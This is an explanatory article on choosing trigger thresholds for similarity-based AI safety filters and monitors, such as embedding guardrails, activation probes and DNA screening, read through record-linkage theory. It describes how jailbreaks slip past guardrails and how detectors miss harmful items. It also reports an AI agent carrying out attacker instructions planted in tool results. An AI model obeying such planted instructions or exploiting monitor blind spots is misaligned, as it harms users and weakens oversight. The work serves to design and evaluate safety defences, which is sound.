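# Setting trigger thresholds for similarity-based AI safety filters and monitors

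## What is a similarity-based safety filter, and what does its threshold decide?

A similarity-based safety filter is a program that compares each new item with a reference set of stored examples of harmful material and acts when the resemblance is strong enough. The item may be a message to a chatbot, the chatbot's reply, an uploaded photograph, an order for synthetic DNA, or the pattern of numbers inside a language model as it reads a prompt. The filter gives each item a similarity score, which measures how closely it resembles one or more examples in the reference set. The operator sets a threshold, the score at which the system changes what it does with the item.

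Statisticians have worked on a closely related problem, record linkage, since the 1960s. They score how well two entries in different files, such as a hospital register and a census, agree on name, birth date and address, then decide how high the score must be to treat the entries as the same person. They usually set two thresholds and have people review the pairs that score between them. It is uncertain how much of this approach applies to safety filters, partly because people who send harmful messages often try to avoid a match, which people filling in a census form seldom do.

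### One message through a filter

Much of the work on text filters concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a language model's safety training. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, defines a guardrail as a check that returns either "allow" or "block". The check can examine the prompt before the model receives it, the model's internal state while it runs, or the finished reply. If the check returns "block", the user sees a standard refusal instead of the model's answer.

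WSO2's *Semantic Prompt Guard* is a simple example of a similarity-based filter. It is a commercial add-on for the gateway software between a company's users and a language model. An administrator writes a list of denied phrases. When a message arrives, a separate embedding model converts it into a vector, a list of numbers (1,536 in the sample configuration). Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The guard computes the similarity between the message's vector and each denied phrase's vector, and blocks the message if any similarity reaches the threshold, 0.65 by default. Only the highest similarity matters, and adding phrases can never lower it. If an administrator adds phrases without changing the threshold, the guard will therefore block at least as many messages as before, including harmless ones.

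The same product also accepts a list of allowed phrases, and the guard blocks any message that isn't similar enough to at least one of them to meet the threshold. Raising the threshold therefore makes the guard block fewer messages when it uses the denied list and more when it uses the allowed list.

Some systems also store harmless examples. Galinkin and Sablotny (2025), in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, put known jailbreaks and ordinary prompts into one database and classified each new prompt by its nearest stored neighbours. *Beyond sequence similarity* (Abel, Alexanian and colleagues, 2026) reports that the prevailing method of DNA screening similarly flags an order when its "Best Match" in a comprehensive database is a known sequence of concern, meaning a regulated gene or protein. Under either rule, an item can be close to a harmful example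 and still pass because a harmless example is closer.

A filter can also refer an item to a person instead of blocking or passing it. DNA providers usually do this with flagged orders, as *CRC-Screen* (2026) describes, and sometimes ask the customer for further assurances.

### The kinds of similarity score

Image filters usually score similarity by the distance between two hashes. A cryptographic hash is a short code that changes completely if a single bit of the file changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash is computed from visual features such as coarse brightness patterns, so a resized or recompressed copy should receive nearly the same code. Software compares two codes by their Hamming distance, the number of bits in which they differ. Two 256-bit codes that differ in 20 bits agree in the other 236, a similarity of 0.92. In *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual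 hashing techniques*, McKeown and Buchanan (2023) compared about 50 million random pairs of photographs. With PDQ, a 256-bit perceptual hash from Facebook, the pairs differed on average in half their bits, as random codes would, with a standard deviation of about 8 bits (3.2%). The closest pair differed in only 10 bits. Some of the close pairs may be near-copies, since McKeown and Buchanan had removed only exact duplicates, but the average distance between unrelated pictures is clearly a poor guide to the rare close pairs that cause false matches.

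DNA and protein screening relies on alignment, in which software lays the ordered sequence alongside a stored one and measures how well the letters agree. For example, the invented fragments ATG GCA TTA CGT and ATG GCT CTG CGA agree in 8 of 12 letters, or 67%. But both encode the same four amino acids (methionine, alanine, leucine, arginine), because several DNA triplets can stand for one amino acid, so after translation they agree 100%. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (Kato, Ndudzo and colleagues, 2026) explains that providers therefore compare orders at both the DNA and protein levels and send matches above set thresholds to further review.

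Word overlap is the simplest score for text. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) uses, among other measures, the Jaccard similarity of two texts' word sets, which is the number of words they share divided by the number of different words in both together. "How do I pick a lock" and "how do I open a lock" share five words out of seven, which gives 0.71. If the score counts three-word sequences instead, they share one out of seven, or 0.14. A threshold of 0.4 would match the two sentences on the first score but not on the second, so a threshold can only be interpreted alongside its score. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) also uses 0.4 as a cutoff for copied text, but on a different overlap measure, ROUGE-1. The strictest version requires an exact match of a sequence of words. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (2026) tested a filter that refuses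 any continuation completing a listed work's word sequence, and it fired on none of 850 ordinary prompts. Such a filter can miss paraphrases, which keep the meaning but share few words with the original.

Embeddings address that weakness. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors **a** and **b**:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖**a**‖ × ‖**b**‖)

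Here ‖**a**‖ is the length of the vector **a**, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In two dimensions, suppose a denied phrase has the vector (3, 4) and a message has the vector (4, 3). The numerator is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. A second message at (5, 0) scores 15/25 = 0.60, so a filter with a threshold of 0.65 would let it through. A message at (6, 8) scores 1, because it points in the same direction as the phrase and the formula divides out length.

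The last kind of score is computed from a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it passes from layer to layer as it processes text. In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) store the activations from about 65,000 examples labelled malicious or benign. For a new input, their detector finds the nearest stored examples by cosine similarity at each of several layers and calculates the share that are malicious. Seven malicious neighbours out of ten would give a layer a score of 0.7. The detector then averages the scores across layers and compares the result with a threshold.

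A detector can also replace the stored examples with a single learned direction. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) subtracts the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones, then measures how far a new activation extends along the difference. It sets the threshold two standard deviations above the mean score of harmless prompts, so that about 97.5% of them should pass. That figure assumes the scores are roughly bell-shaped. If the shape of the distribution is unknown, up to 20% could lie that far above the mean. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes small classifiers, called probes, that also take activations as input. The simplest learns a direction from labelled examples and scores a prompt by averaging the cosine formula's numerator over the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words). Google DeepMind drew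 on this work when it added probes to its Gemini models to guard against cyber misuse.

### Counting the errors

A yes-or-no decision has four possible outcomes. A flag on a harmful item is a true positive (TP), and a flag on a harmless item is a false positive (FP), or false alarm. A harmful item that passes is a false negative (FN), or miss, and a harmless item that passes is a true negative (TN). The standard measures are ratios of these counts:

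- The false-positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), is the share of harmless items that the system flags.
- Recall, TP / (TP + FN), is the share of harmful items that it flags. The miss rate is one minus recall.
- Precision, TP / (TP + FP), is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful.
- The base rate, (TP + FN) divided by all items, is the share of items that are truly harmful before anyone sees a score.

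Suppose a chat service receives 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 100 are harmful, so its base rate of harmful messages is 0.01%. We can show what a threshold does with just ten invented messages, a far higher share of which are harmful.

| Score | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | harmful | harmful | harmless | harmful | harmless | harmless | harmful | harmless | harmless | harmless |

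The harmless message at 0.71 might be a nurse's question about fatal doses, and the harmful one at 0.42 a dangerous request in the form of a school exercise. Three thresholds give these results:

| Threshold | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.60 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 75% | 17% | 75% |
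| 0.40 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 100% | 50% | 57% |

Each row shows an operating point, which is the false-positive rate and recall that a given threshold produces. No threshold sorts all ten messages correctly, because the nurse's message scores higher than two of the harmful ones. Some thresholds are bad choices. For example, 0.70 catches the same two harmful messages as 0.75 but adds a false alarm.

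Real filters also trade false positives against misses. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), whose detector is a classifier trained on embeddings, flags 5.4% of harmless prompts at a threshold of 0.25. At that threshold, the detector missed one harmful prompt with innocent-looking framing, which it caught only at 0.03. *Reflex-Guard* therefore proposes the lower threshold only for prompts that show signs of such framing. In early tests by Galinkin and Sablotny, looking up the single nearest stored prompt gave a false-positive rate of 3.1% and a miss rate of 12.0%. A classifier trained on a different set of embeddings had a false-positive rate of 0.9% and a miss rate of 21.9%. Which method is better depends on how much harm each kind of error causes.

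A coarse score also limits where the threshold can be set. The 64-bit image hashes in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) could not meet a limit of one false match per 100 million comparisons, because that would have required a Hamming distance below zero. A limit this strict is reasonable for a large database, since checking an image against a million stored hashes takes a million comparisons, and even at that rate up to 1% of innocent images would match something.

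Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. The ten messages form 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs, and the harmful message scores higher in 20, so the AUROC is 0.83 whatever the threshold. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, objects that "an operator, however, does not deploy an AUROC". In one of Gao's tests, a probe predicted whether an AI agent would carry out an attacker's instructions planted in a tool result it had just read. The probe's AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold fixed beforehand to allow false alarms in 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions. Gao had required at least 40 such cases in advance, so the exact recall is uncertain, but a simple example shows how such a result can arise. If every harmful item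 scores 0.5, nine-tenths of harmless items score lower and one-tenth score higher, the AUROC is 0.90, yet every threshold with a false-positive rate under 10% misses every harmful item.

### Filters that block and monitors that alert

The effect of an error depends on what happens after an item is flagged. A filter in the narrow sense blocks the item, while a monitor lets it through and alerts a person or a second system. (Usage varies, and some authors call a system a monitor even if a high score stops the reply.) Suppose the imagined chat service runs at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. About 1,000 of its 999,900 harmless messages then score above the threshold each day. As a filter, the system refuses 1,000 legitimate requests. As a monitor, it refuses none but produces 1,000 needless alerts, which at two minutes each take about 33 hours to read. When a flag is correct, the filter prevents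 the harmful answer, while the monitor helps only if somebody acts on the alert in time.

Designers set thresholds accordingly. Azov and colleagues treat their detector as a filter that must raise few false alarms, so they choose the threshold that misses least while flagging no more than one in 1,000 harmless validation examples. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) gives one detector two thresholds. The threshold for flagging maximises F1, an average of precision and recall, and the threshold for blocking maximises precision alone. Ofcom, the UK regulator, makes a similar division in its *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), which concern intimate images shared without consent. The draft lets a platform take a matching image down at once if it has enough assurance in its matching technology.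 Otherwise, the match is a reason to suspect the image and review it. The draft also requires review the first time an image matches a hash from an unverified source.

How much a false-positive rate disrupts users also depends on what the operator counts as one item, and a rate that is tolerable per message may be too high per conversation. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) calibrates its thresholds on whole interactions because a single false flag can interrupt an otherwise harmless session. Gao calculates that a 5% false-positive rate per check becomes a 40% chance of at least one false flag over ten checks if the errors are independent (1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40).

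An operator has to choose a threshold by weighing the harm from false alarms against the harm from missed detections. The operator must then estimate how often each error occurs, even though nobody has checked the true status of most messages, and notice when those rates shift because traffic, reference sets or models have changed. In Gao's agent experiment, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases.

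## How does record linkage arrive at two thresholds and a review zone?

If every birth certificate and hospital file carried a reliable personal number, a computer could link records by matching the numbers. Without one, it has to compare details that people share, change and misspell. One person's records may disagree because they moved house, and a father and son with the same name may have records that agree.

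Binette and Steorts (2022), in *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution*, trace the term "record linkage" to a 1946 paper by Halbert Dunn, who saw linkage as an administrative problem that could be solved by giving everyone a birth certificate number and keeping a central index. The first automatic method for files without such a number came in 1959.

### Newcombe's births and marriages

In *Automatic Linkage of Vital Records*, Newcombe, Kennedy and colleagues (1959) set out to link 34,138 births in British Columbia in 1955 with 114,471 marriages there over the preceding decade. They wanted to follow families through official records, partly to study inherited disease and the effects of low-level radiation. In about 10% of the true links involving live births, some identifying detail differed between the two records.

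Comparing every birth record with every marriage record would have taken about 370 years, because there were 3.9 billion pairs and their computer compared about one pair every three seconds. They therefore compared a birth with a marriage only if both records had the same Soundex codes for the husband's surname and the wife's maiden name. Soundex reduces a name to its first letter and three digits, so names that sound alike usually get the same code. Statisticians now call this way of limiting comparisons "blocking".

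For each pair that remained, the computer added up scores for birthplaces, initials, ages and full surnames. Each score was the base-2 logarithm of a ratio, the frequency of that agreement or disagreement in genuine links divided by its frequency in pairs brought together by accident. An agreement 16 times as common in genuine links adds 4 points, and a disagreement 16 times as common in accidental pairs subtracts 4. Agreement on a rare value counts for more. It means little if both records give British Columbia as the birthplace of husband and wife, but if both give Switzerland for one and New Zealand for the other, they very probably belong together. When a detail is usually recorded correctly, the score for agreement is roughly −log₂ of the value's frequency, so a birthplace shared by one person in four adds 2 points and one shared by one in 1,000 adds about 10.

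Newcombe and colleagues treated totals between −10 and +10 as uncertain, since 10 points correspond to odds of about 1,000 to 1. They checked their results by looking up the full Christian names on the original registration forms for pairs in that range. They estimated that the procedure found 98.3% of the possible links and that 0.7% of its links were spurious. Differing Soundex codes caused a loss of 1.6%, so almost all the missed links were pairs that the computer had never scored.

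### The model of Fellegi and Sunter

Newcombe's group had a sensible score and a range of scores it treated as uncertain, but no proof that the edges of that range were in the best place. *A Theory for Record Linkage* (Fellegi and Sunter, 1969) supplied that proof, and its model is still the usual starting point for linkage software.

Take one record from each file and compare them field by field. The result is a comparison vector, written γ, such as "surname agrees, birth date agrees, postcode differs". It can be more detailed, with entries such as "surname agrees and is Brown" or "address missing from one record". Every possible pair belongs either to the matched set M, if both records describe the same person, or to the unmatched set U. Each comparison vector then has two probabilities:

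m(γ) = P(γ, given that the pair is in M)

u(γ) = P(γ, given that the pair is in U)

For agreement on a single field, m is high if both files record the field accurately, and u is high if unrelated people often share a value. Sex, for example, has a high m but a u of about one half, so agreement on it is weak evidence. The match weight is the logarithm of m/u.

There are three possible decisions about a pair: link, non-link and possible link. A possible link goes to a person for review. Fellegi and Sunter define two error rates:

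μ = P(link, given that the pair is in U)

λ = P(non-link, given that the pair is in M)

In the terms used for safety filters, μ is a false-positive rate, and λ is the share of true matches that the computer rejects without review. The user sets a limit on each. Fellegi and Sunter call a rule optimal if it sends the fewest pairs to review among all rules that stay within both limits. They chose this aim because review required expensive manual work, and *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review* (2026) still describes it as extremely resource-intensive.

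The optimal rule has four steps:

1. Calculate m/u for every possible comparison vector and sort the vectors from the highest ratio to the lowest.
2. Starting at the top, link each vector in turn, adding up the values of u until the next one would take the total above μ.
3. Starting at the bottom, reject each vector in turn, adding up the values of m until the next one would take the total above λ.
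4. Send whatever is left in the middle to review.

The score of the last vector linked is the upper threshold, and the score of the last one rejected is the lower threshold. Both follow from the two error limits and the probabilities m and u, so the user never picks a score directly.

### A worked example

Suppose two files have three fields in common, with these invented probabilities of agreement:

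| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.01 | +6.6 | −4.3 |
| Birth date | 0.97 | 0.003 | +8.3 | −5.1 |
| Postcode | 0.80 | 0.02 | +5.3 | −2.3 |

The weight for agreement is log₂(m/u), and the weight for disagreement is log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)). A different postcode is weaker evidence against a match than a different birth date, because people's postcodes change when they move.

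Suppose also that the fields are independent once we know whether the pair is a match. We can then multiply the probabilities and add the weights. For surname and postcode agreeing while the birth date differs, m is 0.95 × 0.03 × 0.80 = 0.0228 and u is 0.01 × 0.997 × 0.02 = 0.0001994. The weight is 6.6 − 5.1 + 5.3 = 6.8. With μ = 0.0001 and λ = 0.01, the eight possible patterns fall out as follows:

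| Fields that agree | m | u | Match weight | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.7372 | 0.0000006 | 20.2 | link |
| Surname, birth date | 0.1843 | 0.0000294 | 12.6 | link |
| Birth date, postcode | 0.0388 | 0.0000594 | 9.4 | link |
| Surname, postcode | 0.0228 | 0.0001994 | 6.8 | review |
| Birth date only | 0.0097 | 0.0029106 | 1.7 | review |
| Surname only | 0.0057 | 0.0097706 | −0.8 | non-link |
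| Postcode only | 0.0012 | 0.0197406 | −4.0 | non-link |
| None | 0.0003 | 0.9672894 | −11.7 | non-link |

The u values of the top three patterns add up to 0.0000894. Linking the fourth too would bring the total to 0.0002888, above the limit of 0.0001. The m values of the bottom three patterns add up to 0.0072, and rejecting "birth date only" too would bring that total to 0.0169, above the limit of 0.01. The two remaining patterns go to review, and together they contain 3.25% of the matches and 0.31% of the non-matches.

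This rule leaves a little of each error limit unused. The full version uses the remainder by deciding some boundary cases at random. Here it would link a random 5% of the pairs that agree on surname and postcode, and reject a random 29% of those that agree only on birth date. That shrinks the review zone slightly, but two identical cases can then get different decisions. Fellegi and Sunter show that randomising is unnecessary if the user accepts the error levels that result from treating all pairs with the same agreement pattern alike. The rule in the table is optimal for limits of 0.0000894 and 0.0072.

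The review zone disappears if the user tolerates a high enough error rate. Raising λ from 1% to 4% would let the computer reject both middle patterns, leaving one threshold and nothing for clerks to review.

### Why no other rule needs less review

The proof relies on the fact that linking a pattern uses up some of the allowed false-link rate μ, in proportion to the pattern's u, and resolves some true matches, in proportion to its m. For a fixed μ, linking the patterns with the highest ratio of m to u therefore resolves the most true matches.

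In the example, linking "birth date, postcode" uses 0.0000594 of the allowance and links 3.88% of all true matches. Using the same amount on "surname, postcode" would link only about 30% of the pairs with that pattern, or 0.68% of all true matches, and leave 3.2% more of all true matches for a clerk to review. Any rule that links a pattern lower on the list while leaving a higher one unlinked can be improved in the same way, by moving allowance from the lower pattern to the higher one. At the bottom of the list, rejecting a pattern uses up λ in proportion to m and clears away non-matches in proportion to u, so the computer should first reject the patterns with the lowest m/u.

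The rule is a likelihood-ratio test run twice. The first run tests the hypothesis that the pair is a non-match, and rejecting it at significance level μ produces a link. The second tests the hypothesis that the pair is a match and rejects it at level λ. If neither hypothesis is rejected, the pair goes to review. Dasylva, Goussanou and colleagues (2019) point out in *Revisiting the probabilistic method of record linkage* that with a single threshold, the method is an application of the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933), under which a likelihood-ratio test has the highest recall among all tests with a given false-positive rate.

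This argument does not depend on the base rate. Fellegi and Sunter prove that their rule minimises review among matches and, separately, among non-matches, so it minimises total review whatever the proportion of matches. They add that the base rate would matter if the aim were to minimise the total number of errors or some measure of cost, as in the cost-based rules that other statisticians developed at about the same time.

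The US Census Bureau's experience suggests that the method can reduce clerical work. *Matching and Record Linkage* (Winkler, 1993) compares two rounds of removing duplicates from a list of six million farm records. In 1987, a rule based on intuition marked 6.6% of the records as duplicates and sent 28.9% to clerks, who spent 14,000 hours finding another 7.5%. In 1992, software based on the Fellegi–Sunter model marked 12.8% as duplicates and sent 19.7% to clerks, who found another 8.1% in 6,500 hours. The newer software also handled typing errors better, so the decision rule doesn't account for all of the improvement.

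### A small error rate and thousands of false links

A limit of μ = 0.0001 looks strict. Suppose, however, that each of the two files in the example has 10,000 records and that 8,000 people appear in both. There are then 100 million possible pairs, of which 8,000 are matches and 99,992,000 are not. The three linked patterns produce:

- 8,000 × 0.9603 ≈ 7,680 true links
- 99,992,000 × 0.0000894 ≈ 8,940 false links

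The rule has kept within both limits, but 54% of the links are wrong because μ limits errors per non-matching pair, and there are about 12,500 non-matching pairs for every match. *Maximum entropy classification for record linkage* (Lee, Zhang and Kim, 2020) distinguishes μ, which divides the false links by the number of non-matches, from the false link rate, also called the false match rate, which divides them by the number of links. The terms are easy to confuse. Dasylva and colleagues, for example, mention "false match rate" as another name for the false-positive rate.

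The errors are spread unevenly across the agreement patterns. Full agreement gives about 5,900 true links and 60 false ones. Agreement on birth date and postcode without the surname gives 310 true links and 5,940 false ones, so 19 out of 20 of these links are wrong. If the user cut μ to 0.0000006, the computer would link only the pairs that agree on everything, and about 1% of its links would be wrong. The other two patterns would move to review, adding about 10,700 pairs.

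That is a small addition, because the review zone already holds about 311,000 pairs, of which only 260 are matches. A clerk would look through roughly 1,200 pairs to find each match. The theorem guarantees that no other rule could send fewer pairs to review within the same limits, but even that minimum may be too many to review. Here the user might well skip review and lose the 260 matches.

False links increase faster than true ones as the files get larger. If each file has 100,000 records and 80,000 people appear in both, there are ten times as many matches but a hundred times as many non-matches, and the same rule would make about 77,000 true links and 894,000 false ones. Newcombe and colleagues had warned that the share of spurious links would tend to rise in direct proportion to the size of the marriage file, and proposed collecting more identifying details for larger populations.

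### Blocking

Their own share of spurious links was under 1% largely because they had not scored every pair. In one part of the files, requiring both surname codes to agree left 2,174 genuine pairs and 1,232 accidental ones, so most of the remaining pairs were matches before the computer compared anything else. In the example above, fewer than one pair in 12,000 is a match.

Blocking is nearly always necessary for large files. In Winkler's example, two business lists with 300,000 records each form 90 billion pairs, of which about 30 million agree on the postal code. However, if two matching records differ in the blocking field, the pair is never scored and the match is missed. Many matches can be missed this way when the data are poor. On one collection of petroleum sellers' records, the best two blocking criteria together missed 15.1% of a set of known matches, and adding a third reduced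 that to 3.7%. It is now common to use several criteria in turn and keep any pair that satisfies at least one of them.

If the computer compares only records with the same postcode, the 100 million pairs in the example shrink to about 2 million. But 20% of true matches have different postcodes, so 1,600 of the 8,000 are never compared. False links fall from 8,940 to about 6,000, because the pairs that agreed only on surname and birth date are gone. The false-positive rate among the pairs actually compared rises from 0.0000894 to 0.003, because most of the obvious non-matches are gone as well. Murray (2016) explains in *Probabilistic Record Linkage and Deduplication after Indexing, Blocking, and Filtering* that a higher rate is tolerable after such a step, because the main concern is the number of false matches, which is the rate multiplied by the number of non-matching pairs. Readers therefore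 need to know which pairs an error rate refers to before they can interpret it.

Blocking can also change u. Two different people in the same postcode are more likely to be relatives, and so to share a surname, than two people picked at random from the country. Murray notes that probabilities estimated before and after blocking are therefore not interchangeable.

### When the assumptions fail

The example multiplied the probabilities for three fields, which assumes that the fields are conditionally independent. Among true matches, an error in one field doesn't make an error in another more likely, and the same is true of chance agreements among non-matches. Winkler (2011), in *Machine Learning and Record Linkage*, points out that naive Bayes, a simple machine-learning classification method, makes the same assumption. The assumption greatly reduces how many probabilities are needed. Ten fields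 that either agree or differ produce 1,024 patterns, and without independence each pattern needs its own m and u. With independence, 20 probabilities are enough for all of them.

The independence assumption fails for family members who live together. Suppose the 8,000 people in both files include 100 pairs of twins who share a home. Each twin's record in one file agrees on surname, birth date and postcode with the other twin's record in the second file. That makes about 200 false links with full agreement, where independence predicted 60 from all 100 million pairs. Winkler's 1993 chapter reports the same kind of problem in files of individuals, where departures from independence were moderate among true matches but dramatic among non-matches, because husbands and wives, or brothers and sisters, agree on surname and address together.

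How much this matters depends on whether the user needs only to sort pairs or also needs accurate error rates. Sorting pairs well requires only the right order of patterns, which can hold even when the probabilities are far off. Fellegi and Sunter expected linkage to be quite robust for this reason, provided that the files held enough identifying information. Binette and Steorts describe a 2019 study by Xu and colleagues that partly supports this. Allowing for dependence improved accuracy when the fields were poor at telling people apart, but made little difference when they were good. The error rates are more sensitive to errors in the probabilities. If the twins raise the true u of a pattern fourfold, the pattern may stay at the top of the list while the promised μ becomes wrong. Dasylva and colleagues say that accurate error rates, one of the method's two main attractions, have been hard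 to obtain in practice.

The theorem also takes m and u as known. Fellegi and Sunter gave two ways to estimate them. One combines the frequencies of names and other values with outside knowledge of how often clerks misrecord them. The other uses only the files being linked. With three independent fields, this second method has seven unknowns (three values of m, three of u and the number of matches), and counts of how often the fields agree, singly and together, give seven equations. Later statisticians replaced the equations with the EM algorithm, which starts from a guess at m and u, calculates how likely each pair is to be a match, re-estimates m and u from those probabilities, and repeats until the estimates stabilize.

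The two groups this finds may not be matches and non-matches. Winkler observed that when the fields were names and addresses, the algorithm tended to separate pairs of records with the same address from pairs with different addresses. He got better results by fitting three groups, one of them for different people at the same address.

For the 1990 US census, the Census Bureau estimated the probabilities separately for 457 regions because the best values differed markedly, even between a city and its suburbs. According to Winkler's 2011 paper, well-fitted values typically cut the number of pairs for review to a third or less. Growth in the review zone can also reveal problems in the data. In one week of the 1990 work, the zone grew sharply in three regions because two keypunchers had bypassed the checks on year of birth, so ages in their records could not be compared. Bad estimates are not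 always this easy to notice. Robach, Hof and van de Wiel (2025), in *False Discovery Estimation in Record Linkage*, find that estimates of the share of wrong links taken directly from such models tend to be too low.

Finally, the rule classifies each pair separately. In the example it produced about 16,600 links between two files of 10,000 records. These can't all be correct if each person appears once in each file, because some records must have been linked to several others. Lee and colleagues regard treating pairs separately as a basic flaw in the classical theory, since every record belongs to thousands of pairs. The usual remedy is to enforce one-to-one links, for example by working down the list from the highest weight and skipping any pair that includes a record already linked. By a rough calculation, this would leave fewer than 1,000 of the 8,940 false links in the example, because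 at least one of the records in a false link usually has a stronger true link. But μ and λ describe the links before this clean-up, and the theory provides no error rates for the links that remain. A safety filter can't make the same correction, since any number of messages may resemble one stored example and all of them may be harmful.

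## Can a similarity score be treated as a match weight?

Most parts of record linkage have a counterpart in safety filtering:

| Record linkage | Safety filter |
|---|---|
| A pair of records from two files | A new item and a stored reference example |
| Comparison vector (which fields agree) | Similarity score |
| True match | Harmful item |
| m, the probability of a pattern among matches | Share of harmful items with a given score |
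| u, the probability of a pattern among non-matches | Share of harmless items with that score |
| Link, possible link, non-link | Block, review, allow |
| Clerk | Human reviewer or second check |

A similarity score is only loosely comparable to a match weight. Unlike a match weight, it isn't a ratio of probabilities. A filter also decides about one item after comparing it with thousands of examples, whereas the Fellegi–Sunter rule decides about one pair. And an item can closely resemble a harmful example without being harmful.

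### Turning a score into a likelihood ratio

In the linkage example, a match weight of 6.8 meant that an agreement pattern was about 114 times as common among matches as among non-matches. A cosine similarity of 0.68 doesn't give such a ratio, because it is calculated from only two vectors and doesn't reflect how often harmless messages score 0.68. Unrelated texts might rarely get that score with one embedding model and typically get it with another.

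Labelled data can supply what is missing. Morrison (2016), in *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios*, describes how forensic scientists do this when they compare, for example, a recording of an offender's voice with a suspect's. They score many pairs that they know come from the same source and many that they know come from different sources. They then estimate how the scores are distributed in each group and divide one density by the other. For a filter, the ratio at score s is

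LR(s) = f₁(s) / f₀(s)

where f₁ is the density of scores among harmful items and f₀ the density among harmless ones. If 4% of harmful messages and 0.1% of harmless messages score between 0.70 and 0.72, a message in that range has a likelihood ratio of 40. Its match weight is log₂ 40, or 5.3. Analysts can estimate the densities with smoothed histograms or bell curves. They can also use logistic regression, which assumes that the logarithm of the ratio changes in a straight line with the score.

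Some filters skip this conversion. Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi describe one in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*. It keeps a Japanese chatbot on the subject of export controls by averaging the embeddings of 86 on-topic questions and refusing any message whose cosine similarity to that average falls below a threshold. They chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on those 86 questions and 86 off-topic ones. With equal numbers in each group, accuracy normally peaks where the two groups' score densities cross, and at that score the likelihood ratio is 1 and the match weight is zero. The threshold therefore suits traffic that is half off-topic, and it doesn't show how strong the evidence is at other scores.

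Even after conversion, the ratio describes the average message with a given score and may be wrong for a particular one. Newcombe's group gave more weight to agreement on a rare birthplace than on a common one, but cosine similarity makes no such adjustment. Suppose two messages each score 0.80, one against a stored example worded like an everyday medical question and the other against an example full of terms that hardly anyone uses. Both get the same ratio, although harmless messages score that high against the medical example far more often.

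Morrison measured this problem by simulating a population of 1,000 sources, so that the true ratios were known. Ratios calculated from differences alone had a median error of 0.192 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, compared with 0.050 for ratios calculated directly from the measurements. Neumann and Ausdemore (2019), in *Defence Against the Modern Arts*, conclude that score-based ratios may be useful for making decisions but are unsafe as measures of the strength of evidence, because they can overstate or understate it unpredictably. This unpredictability is less serious for a filter than for a court, since a filter mainly needs to sort items, but it becomes serious if an operator uses the ratio as evidence against an individual user.

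### When a higher score is weaker evidence

A threshold flags every item above a certain score, whereas the Fellegi–Sunter rule flags the items with the highest likelihood ratio first. The two agree at every threshold only if the likelihood ratio never falls as the score rises.

An analyst can check this on the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from high to low. Lowering the threshold slightly adds harmful items in proportion to f₁ and harmless items in proportion to f₀, so the slope of the curve is the likelihood ratio at that score. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, prove that the ratio never falls as the score rises exactly when the curve is concave, meaning it never gets steeper from left to right. Medlock and Oppenheim (2020), in *Optimal ROC Curves from Score Variable Threshold Tests*, show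 that a concave curve also makes thresholding optimal in the Neyman–Pearson sense. The same condition applies when banks set credit-score cutoffs, as *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates* explains.

The condition can fail if the closest copies of harmful text come mostly from people who are quoting it. Here is an invented case:

| Score | Share of harmful messages | Share of harmless messages | Likelihood ratio |
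|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 or more | 10% | 0.2% | 50 |
| 0.70 to 0.89 | 40% | 0.1% | 400 |
| 0.50 to 0.69 | 30% | 3.0% | 10 |
| Below 0.50 | 20% | 96.7% | 0.2 |

Suppose the operator can accept a false-positive rate of 0.2%. A threshold of 0.90 uses the whole allowance and catches 10% of harmful messages. Flagging only the messages between 0.70 and 0.89 would catch 40% and use half the allowance. Also flagging a random half of the messages above 0.90 would use the other half and bring recall to 45%.

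A common fix is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which merges neighbouring score bands whenever their ratios are in the wrong order. Here it would merge the top two bands into one with a ratio of 50% / 0.3%, or 167. The ratio would then rise with the score, but the filter would treat the two bands the same. Flagging a random two-thirds of the merged band would use up the allowance and catch 33%. Medlock and Oppenheim give a procedure that recovers the full likelihood-ratio test, which in this table means ranking the bands by their ratios. But few operators would want to block looser copies while letting the closest ones through. It would usually be better to add information that separates the two kinds of close copy, such as whether the user is quoting the text to ask about it.

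The likelihood ratio can also fall at high scores without any quotation. Gneiting and Vogel note that if both groups' scores follow bell curves, the ROC curve is concave only if the curves have the same spread. Suppose harmful scores average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and harmless scores average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The likelihood ratio rises to about 800 at a score of 0.8, then drops to 2 at a score of 1.0. The loss would be small here, because only about 2% of harmful messages score above 0.8.

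### The effect of a larger reference set

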